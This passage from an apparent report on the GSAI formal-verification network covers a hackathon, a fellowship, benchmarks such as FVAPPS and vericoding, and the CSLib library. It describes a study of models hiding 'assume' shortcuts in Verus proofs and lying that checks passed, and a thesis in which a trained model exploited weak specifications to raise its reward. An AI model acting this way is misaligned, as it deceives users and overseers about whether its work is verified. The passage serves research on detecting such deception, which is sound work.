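The project used Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. If a programmer writes "assume" before a statement, Verus accepts the statement without proof. This is useful as a placeholder in unfinished work, but it also makes cheating easy. A model that has to prove that a function returns the smallest item in a list could add the line "assume that the result is the smallest item", and the ordinary check would succeed. Verus also has a "no-cheating" mode, which detects such shortcuts.

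The team looked for two kinds of dishonesty. In a hollow proof, the model hides a shortcut and then denies using it. In a "grounded lie", the model judges that its proof has failed but, under pressure, claims that it succeeded.

The team asked the model "did your last check pass?" and counted a false answer as a lie, because the model had already seen the result of that check. A wrong yes to "is your proof complete?" could just be overconfidence. The team also compared the model's judgment of its proofs with the verifier's results. If that judgment was too unreliable, the benchmark gave no verdict on honesty, because nobody could tell what the model believed.

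The researchers wrote 121 tasks of graded difficulty and ran a pilot on two versions of DeepSeek-V4, an open-weight Chinese model. Both reported their results honestly under deadline pressure, although the team had shown that the models could cheat. This offers only limited reassurance, because the two models belong to the same family. Even honest reports from a model on all 121 tasks would rule out only a rate of lying above about 2.5%, with 95% confidence.

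The pilot therefore provides little evidence about AI honesty in general. The method is more valuable than this first result because other researchers can run the same test on models that are more likely to lie. People who just want sound proofs can already turn on the no-cheating mode and ignore the model's statements.

### How big was it?

The number of participants, the number of local sites and the prizes are unclear. Four people had signed up for the Montréal site while its organisers were still accepting applications, so the final number of sign-ups and the attendance may have been different. Nine projects are known, but there may have been more.

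Apart's other events give a rough idea of the scale. Apart has run more than 50 sprints, with over 8,700 participants and 1,700 projects in total, or an average of about 170 participants and 34 projects per sprint. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 500 people took part in Apart's January 2026 hackathon on AI manipulation and submitted 70 projects across 26 countries.

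That is about five participants per project over all the sprints and seven in January. If these ratios held in May and Apart received only the nine projects it listed, the hackathon had between 45 and 65 participants. That is much smaller than an average sprint, but still large for a GSAI event, since the monthly seminar drew 15–25 live listeners. If Apart received many more projects than it listed, the hackathon would be closer to the average size.

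A smaller turnout would not be surprising, because learning Dafny or Lean takes time, whereas anyone who uses a chatbot can think of a way to test it for manipulation. Apart's biosecurity hackathon, held four weeks earlier, also required specialist knowledge, and its organisers expected more than 100 teams. But that event had $6,000 in prizes, over 40 judges and a sponsor for each of its four tracks. It is unclear who paid for the hackathon on secure program synthesis.

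In *Apr May 2026 AI security via formal methods* (2026), Dougherty recommended the hackathon's talks, which took place throughout the weekend and were recorded for people who missed them. One speaker came from Sigil Logic, a new company that was hiring.

No second hackathon on the subject has been announced. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), planned for 11–13 December, is about distinguishing rogue AI agents from agents that people are steering.

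### The fellowship

Apart invited the best teams to apply for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship, which it also ran with Atlas. Applications were originally due on 26 May, two days after the hackathon ended, but Apart extended the deadline to 31 May. People who had not been at the hackathon could apply too.

Fellows worked in small teams on projects that mentors proposed. The fellowship covered the same four subjects as the hackathon. In the specification tracks, teams might build an editor that helps people turn informal requirements into Lean. In another track, they might build an "arena" where several programs written from the same specification compete on correctness, robustness and speed.

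By late May there were 14 mentors or streams. The mentors included Erik Meijer, a well-known programming language designer; Shriram Krishnamurthi, a computer scientist at Brown University; and Mike Dodds, who had warned the Proof Scaling Meeting about specifications in 2024. None of the three had signed the GSAI position paper.

Dougherty, who writes the newsletter, helped assess the mentors' applications. In an emergency issue, *Apply to Mentor Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship by May 5th* (2026), Dougherty hinted that proposals for AI security products would get "Very Special Bonus Points". Dougherty therefore had some influence over both what the fellows would study and who heard about the programme.

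The timetable had projects starting on 15 June, teams submitting their final work in August or September, and a demonstration day in September or October. Apart asked participants for at least eight hours a week and did not require any particular background. At that minimum, four months comes to about 140 hours, or three and a half weeks of full-time work. This made the fellowship possible for people with jobs, but it is not much time for a beginner to learn a proof assistant and finish publishable research.

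Fellows and mentors were unpaid by default, but could ask for money if they could not take part without it. Teams got computing resources, AI model credits and a project manager from Apart. Funding was also available for travel to the demonstration day.

In its partnered fellowships, Apart Research handles recruitment, management and help with publication, while the partner provides the research mentors. This division of labour suited the field because the specialists did not also have to run everything, as Lummis and Dougherty had.

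It is unclear how many fellows Apart accepted, how many of the 14 projects went ahead, and whether they have led to papers or jobs. Fourteen small teams would probably total a few dozen people. Apart told prospective mentors they could use the four months to try out people they might hire, so jobs would be as good a sign of success as papers.

### Set beside MATS

MATS, the largest comparable programme for AI safety researchers, has trained far more people and gives them much more support.

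| | Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | unclear | 446 in four years |
| Mentors | 14 mentors or streams | more than 100 in four years |
| Length | about four months, at least 8 hours a week | 12 weeks in summer 2026 |
| Stipend | none by default | $15,000 |
| Computing | resources and credits, amount unclear | $12,000 |
| Papers | unclear | more than 150 |

MATS also provides housing and meals, and reports that about 80% of its former fellows work in AI safety or security. It built this record over four years, so the new fellowship's single summer is not directly comparable.

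A supporter of the GSAI seminar had complained that such programmes gave GSAI little attention. The complaint is partly fair, since Apart had run dozens of sprints before it held one on formal methods, and its own research is on another subject.

But general programmes have given the field some attention. MATS has a category called "Theoretical Alignment and Formal Methods". In MATS's *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham (Dj)*, Dvijotham, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, proposes to adapt formal specifications of unsafe behaviour from robotics and computer systems to AI agents, and to find out what cannot be formally specified. This is very close to GSAI. MATS also lists Theorem as a company co-founded by its former fellows, so a general programme helped train people behind Anthropic's work on open-source libraries.

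A lack of mentors does not seem to explain the shortage of places. The call for mentors was open only from 28 April to 5 May, but the fellowship had 14 mentors or streams by the end of May. Many specialists were evidently willing to supervise newcomers once someone else did the organising.

The complaint applies more strongly to the parts of GSAI that deal with the physical world. None of the nine hackathon projects built a world model, and the fellowship had no track on world models.

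### Secure code and safe effects

The calls for mentors and fellows do not mention GSAI, and the two programmes had narrower aims than the 2024 position paper. Secure program synthesis, as *How to solve secure program synthesis* defines it, requires only a proof about the program, whereas the position paper also proposed guarantees about effects on the world.

A hackathon team given the water tank from the earlier example could have extracted rules for the valve from an old manual, checked that the rules were complete, generated a controller and tried to fool the proof checker. No track would have required the team to find out how fast water flows through the pipe, which is the figure the engineer got wrong.

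The hackathon was closer to the original plan on specifications than the Proof Scaling Meeting, which had focused on proofs. Apart Research told fellowship applicants that as code became easier to generate, the bottleneck was moving to specification and validation. Two of the four tracks were therefore on the problem Dodds had called urgent.

The specifications were still much easier than the ones in the position paper. The biosecurity team defined who may open a file but did not try to define which biological data could harm people. Its policy was a list of conditions on clearance, training and dates, so a solver could search for cases that broke it. A definition of harm would also have to cover what someone could make with the data, which the solver could not search for without a model of biology.

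The programmes also shared the newsletter's newer aim of AI security, but only some of the nine projects addressed it directly. *Hollow Proofs* tested models that might deceive their users. RAFT added checks to the hurried Python code that AI researchers write. A small AI reviewer then found 95% of bugs and backdoors in a widely used AI library, compared with 46% in unmodified code. Most of the other projects would be equally useful for software outside AI, such as a bank's or a games company's.

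## Research done jointly by members of the network

The results of the fellowship are unclear, but people from the GSAI network had been working together long before it began. They built two benchmarks, helped start a software library, and wrote an essay setting out a research agenda. None of these teams is known to have first met at a GSAI event, and nearly all the work is about ordinary software.

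### FVAPPS and the crooked election

Quinn Dougherty and Ronak Mehta presented the FVAPPS benchmark at the Proof Scaling Meeting in December 2024. The meeting can't have brought them together, because *Proving the Coding Interview* (Dougherty and Mehta, 2025) used AI models they had accessed by early November. FAR.AI, which had hosted the workshop behind the position paper, provided administrative support, and two other members of the network, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, commented on early versions of the paper.

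A language model generated the published benchmark's 4,715 tasks from programming puzzles. For 2,089 of the tasks, it also wrote a program that passed some simple tests. For 1,083 of those, Lean's random testing found no counterexample to the theorems.

In task 23, a candidate wants everyone's vote as cheaply as possible. Each voter will either take a bribe or vote for free once enough others support the candidate. Suppose one voter costs 5 coins, another costs 3, and each will follow the other. The cheapest plan is to bribe the second voter for 3 coins, after which the first votes for free.

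The task requires proving four theorems about the program's answer: it is never negative, it never exceeds the total of all the bribes, it is zero if no voter needs anyone else's example, and it is zero in one specific case of this kind. A human volunteer spent ten hours writing the program and had no time left for the proofs. Anthropic's Sonnet also wrote a program, but failed in 100 rounds to prove that its answer never exceeded the total of the bribes.

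*CLEVER* (2025), the paper on a competing benchmark, gives a much shorter solution, a program that always answers 0. This program satisfies all four theorems, and the proof that Sonnet failed to complete takes only one line for it. But the program is wrong in the example above, where the answer is 3. Dougherty and Mehta had warned that their theorems might not cover everything a user would want.

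### From a specification to a checked proof

The vericoding benchmark of September 2025 was a larger effort. Eight of its 13 authors worked at the Beneficial AI Foundation, including Dougherty and Theodore Ehrenborg, and five at MIT, including Max Tegmark. The two groups already had close ties through Tegmark, so the project is only weak evidence that GSAI events brought people together. Ehrenborg presented it at the seminar six months after it came out.

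The benchmark has 12,504 specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. Of the Lean specifications, 4,715 came from FVAPPS, so one project in the network built on another.

One Lean task in *A benchmark for vericoding* is to add two binary numbers. The specification represents a number as a list of bits with the lowest first, so 6 is 0, 1, 1. It defines the value of a list by two rules:

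- The value of an empty list is 0.
- The value of a list that starts with bit x is x plus twice the value of the rest.

The theorem to prove is that if v and w contain only 0s and 1s, then so does add(v, w), and its value is the value of v plus the value of w. The file has gaps for the program and the proof, and the AI has to fill both.

The program can use schoolbook addition, like the code that Tegmark's group extracted from a neural network. At each position, the bits a and b, the carry c, the written digit s and the new carry c′ satisfy a + b + c = s + 2c′. The program treats missing bits as 0 and writes down any carry left at the end. Given 3 (the list 1, 1) and 1 (the list 1), it produces 0, 0, 1, which is 4.

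The theorem doesn't mention carries, but the program needs them, so to prove the theorem the AI has to find a more general statement: starting with carry c, the result has the value V + W + c, where V and W are the values of v and w. This is true when both lists are empty, because the result is then just the carry.

Otherwise, let V′ and W′ be the values of the remaining bits, so that V = a + 2V′ and W = b + 2W′. If the statement holds for these shorter lists, the value of the whole result is

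s + 2(V′ + W′ + c′) = (s + 2c′) + 2V′ + 2W′ = (a + b + c) + 2V′ + 2W′ = V + W + c.

The statement therefore holds for lists of every length, and setting c to 0 gives the required sum. The program writes only binary digits and a final carry, so every item in the result is 0 or 1.

Lean then checks each step. The benchmark's software puts the AI's text into the gaps of the original file, so the AI can't weaken the theorem. It also rejects known tricks, such as marking an unfinished proof as complete.

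Even this specification leaves things out. A program that added a million zeros to the end of every answer would satisfy it, because extra zeros there don't change the value. The specification also doesn't limit the running time. In cryptography, where programs add very large numbers, an attacker can sometimes work out a secret key from how long a calculation takes.

### Scores since 2025

Ehrenborg presented success rates of 27% in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, which were the shares of tasks that at least one of nine models solved. The best single model for each language solved 18%, 31% and 68%, respectively.

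A year later, these numbers are out of date. Two of Tegmark's students at MIT wrote theses on the subject in May 2026. One of the theses, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), retested 423 of the better Lean tasks.

| Date | Lean tasks | Model and method | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 423 | GPT-5, five or ten attempts | 22.5% |
| May 2026 | the same 423 | GPT-5.4 without reasoning, five attempts | 24.6% |
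| May 2026 | the same 423 | GPT-5.4 with reasoning and library search, ten calls | 60.3% |
| May 2026 | the same 423 | GPT-5.4 with reasoning and library search, 50 calls | 95.0% |
| October 2026 | 100 different tasks | Opus 5 with a proof-writing agent | 100%, or 96% under stricter rules |

In the old set-up, the newer model was barely better. Most of the improvement came from letting it reason before answering, remember its earlier attempts, search Lean's library for useful facts, and keep trying. The 2025 scores therefore understated what AI could do with better tools.

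The last row is from *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), which used tasks from a different benchmark, VeriSoftBench. The whole run cost about $111. The stricter rules exclude proofs that depend on certain unproved assumptions.

Scores in different languages aren't directly comparable when the tasks differ, so *AlgoVeri*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses the same 77 algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the tested models, solved 40.3% of the Dafny versions, so the high Dafny scores on other benchmarks may partly reflect easier tasks.

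Most vericoding tasks also need fewer than 100 lines of code. The other MIT thesis, Max Tan's *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), introduces a harder test, Dalek-Bench. Its 190 tasks come from the verification of a cryptography library that the messaging app Signal uses, and the largest requires 179 supporting proofs as well as the main one. Tan's proof-writing system did poorly on Dalek-Bench in early trials.

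AI has since written far longer mathematical proofs. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, lists the announcement under September 2026. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) reports that AI agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

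### Better proofs of the wrong thing

Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians have agreed on what it means for centuries, so a checked proof settles whether it is true. A new program has no such agreed statement, so someone has to write a specification for it, and a proof shows only that the program meets that specification, however good or bad it is.

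The vericoding team found this problem in its own benchmark when its members inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations from another language. The AI had solved these tasks without cheating, but they weren't the tasks people had intended.

For a thesis, Tan trained a small open model on such tasks, rewarding it whenever the Dafny verifier accepted its work. The model's average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but much of this progress was false. The training software prevented the model from changing the specifications, but the model learned to exploit ones that were already weak, as the program that always answers 0 does. Tan then removed the faulty tasks and let the model revise its work after reading the verifier's errors. The success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, a smaller but more credible gain.

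More capable AI could make this worse, because it will find gaps in a specification that a weaker model would miss. A perfect proof checker doesn't help, since the proofs are valid.

### CSLib, a shared library for computer science

Lean became popular with mathematicians largely because of Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proofs that anyone can build on. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build a similar library for computer science. The plan is to include standard algorithms and theories of computation, along with tools for verifying code in everyday languages such as Rust and Python. These tools would translate the code into Boole, a simple language inside Lean, and generate the statements to prove.

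Clark Barrett, who signed the position paper and spoke at the GSAI summit, is on the steering committee. At a Google workshop in 2023, Barrett proposed formal verification as the answer to AI that finds security holes, and nobody responded. In the May 2026 talk *CSLib*, Barrett (2026) contrasted this with the March 2025 summit, where almost every talk mentioned formal methods and Barrett was the one who stayed silent.

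The Lean FRO dates the announcement of CSLib to August 2025, five months after the summit. The summit may have encouraged Barrett, but it probably didn't create the team. *CSLib* (Montesi, 2026) attributes the project to "a convergence of ambitions in 2025" among the six members of the steering committee. Of the six, only Barrett had signed the position paper or was a listed speaker at the summit. Three, including the creator of Lean, worked at Amazon, which uses formal methods heavily. The other link to the network was Alexandre Rademaker, a technical lead who worked at Evan Miyazono's nonprofit, Atlas Computing, when the team published its plans.

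The plans illustrate the tools with a short Boole program that starts with a total of 0 and adds 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to n − 1. To verify it, the programmer states that on every pass through the loop, the total is i(i − 1)/2 before the program adds i. This holds at the start, when i is 0. Adding i gives i(i − 1)/2 + i = (i + 1)i/2, so it also holds on the next pass. The loop stops when i reaches n, with a total of n(n − 1)/2. The tools turn this argument into four statements in Lean, and an automatic prover proves all four.

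Barrett and colleagues describe the example program in English as computing the sum of the first n positive integers. For n = 3, that would be 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, but the program returns 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The formal specification also gives 3, so the proof succeeds. Lean can't detect the accidental mismatch with the English description.

By January 2026 the library included several models of computation and a proof that merge sort is correct and needs at most about n log₂ n comparisons to sort n items. The team hopes to cover much of an undergraduate algorithms course by the end of 2026 and to help verify a sizeable real system by the end of 2027. Researchers have started to use the library. For example, *CSLibPremiseBench* (2026) tests how well software finds the facts in CSLib that a new proof needs. Yingchareonthawornchai, the other technical lead, gave an invited talk on the project, *CSLib*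 (2026), at an ICML workshop in July.

### An essay that led to a programme

The essay *How to solve secure program synthesis* (2026), by Max von Hippel, Henniger, Dougherty and Miyazono, has the clearest connection to the network's events. Dougherty had advertised the Proof Scaling Meeting of December 2024, where Miyazono spoke, so the two had at least met through the network, though they may have known each other before. The essay announced plans for the hackathon and fellowship that followed in May 2026, and invited researchers to a Signal group chat.

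Von Hippel and co-authors write the task as P ⊢ (S ⊨ φ), meaning that P proves that the program S satisfies the specification φ. An AI has to produce all three. They thought the task was still unsolved because specifications are hard to write, mathematical proofs differ from proofs about software, real programs are messy, and customers won't pay for proofs.

On specifications, they cite libcrux, a cryptography library with formal proofs. A security review found serious vulnerabilities that the proofs had missed because they covered only narrow properties. They also argue that a note-taking app is harder to verify than a nuclear reactor's controller, because the app depends on many outside services and nobody has said exactly what it should do.

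Von Hippel experienced the commercial problem directly at his start-up, Benchify, which first sold code review based on formal methods but changed its product because customers cared more about speed than about a security hole they might have in a year. The essay proposes addressing this by making specifications useful during programming, for example by having each AI agent work to a precise specification of its own part.

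The essay's argument about mathematics looks weaker now. It contrasts short theorems that need ingenious proofs with software, where each proof step is simple but the statement covers a whole codebase, and argues that AI companies are unlikely to solve the second problem by working on the first. The essay acknowledges one possible counterexample, a recent mathematical proof of hundreds of thousands of lines. Later work by Axiom Math and Anthropic adds two more, and Anthropic's model also verified properties of 123 software libraries. None of this progress makes it easier to decide what a program should do, so the essay's first reason has held up best.

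The essay is also sceptical of a library like CSLib. Miyazono and his co-authors write that they rarely need existing proofs when they verify real software, though they would be glad to be wrong. Miyazono expressed these doubts even though someone at his own nonprofit was helping to lead the project, which suggests that the network didn't require its members to agree.

### Signatories and founders

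The position paper probably did not start a joint research programme. No sizeable group of its 17 authors is known to have developed its framework further in a later paper, and none of the four main joint projects involved more than one of them.

| Project | Authors | Signatories of the position paper | Link to GSAI events |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVAPPS | 2 | 0 | Presented at the Proof Scaling Meeting |
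| Vericoding benchmark | 13 | 1 (Tegmark) | Presented at the seminar |
| CSLib plans | 8 | 1 (Barrett) | Barrett spoke at the summit |
| Essay on secure program synthesis | 4 | 0 | Two authors were involved in the Proof Scaling Meeting |

Signatories at the same university may have written papers together, but they would have done so anyway. The most active collaborators were less senior. Dougherty worked on three of the four projects, and no one else worked on more than one.

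Several participants founded organisations, including Dougherty's Forall, Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, and Theorem. Theorem is the most successful so far because of its work with Anthropic, but Gross and Agrawal had worked together before they started it, so GSAI events probably didn't bring them together. According to the essay, Mike Dodds was setting up a research organisation to work on specifications, the problem he had warned about in December 2024.

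### Safe AI or secure software

All four projects are about software of any kind, and none has a world model or a specification of harm.

Barrett sees such work as a necessary first stage, and calls reasoning about code "base camp" for the Everest of AI safety. One hope is that AI agents could give each other proofs about the code they exchange, instead of relying on trust. Another is that verified programs could help contain AI, since even a superintelligent AI could not make a verified program break the rules in its specification.

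This is a good argument for verifying the software around an AI, such as the system that controls its access to the internet, but it doesn't extend to everything the AI might do by permitted means. For example, a verified compiler will compile a virus as correctly as any other program.

In a talk summary from the Foresight Institute, Miyazono presents Atlas Computing's work as a use of the GSAI architecture to build narrow AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono* page describes a project with a narrower aim, an AI tool for writing, reviewing and validating specifications of computer code. Such a tool would address the weakness that FVAPPS and Tan's thesis exposed, but only for code.

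Members of the network have done some joint work on the behaviour of AI systems. ARIA's grants paid for part of it, including research on combining stability proofs. Agustín Martinez Suñé's work with Tan Zhi-Xuan, a signatory, is another example. After Martinez Suñé posted on the mailing list, Miyazono gave $500 for SafePlanBench. This is the clearest case of a GSAI channel directly helping research on safe AI.
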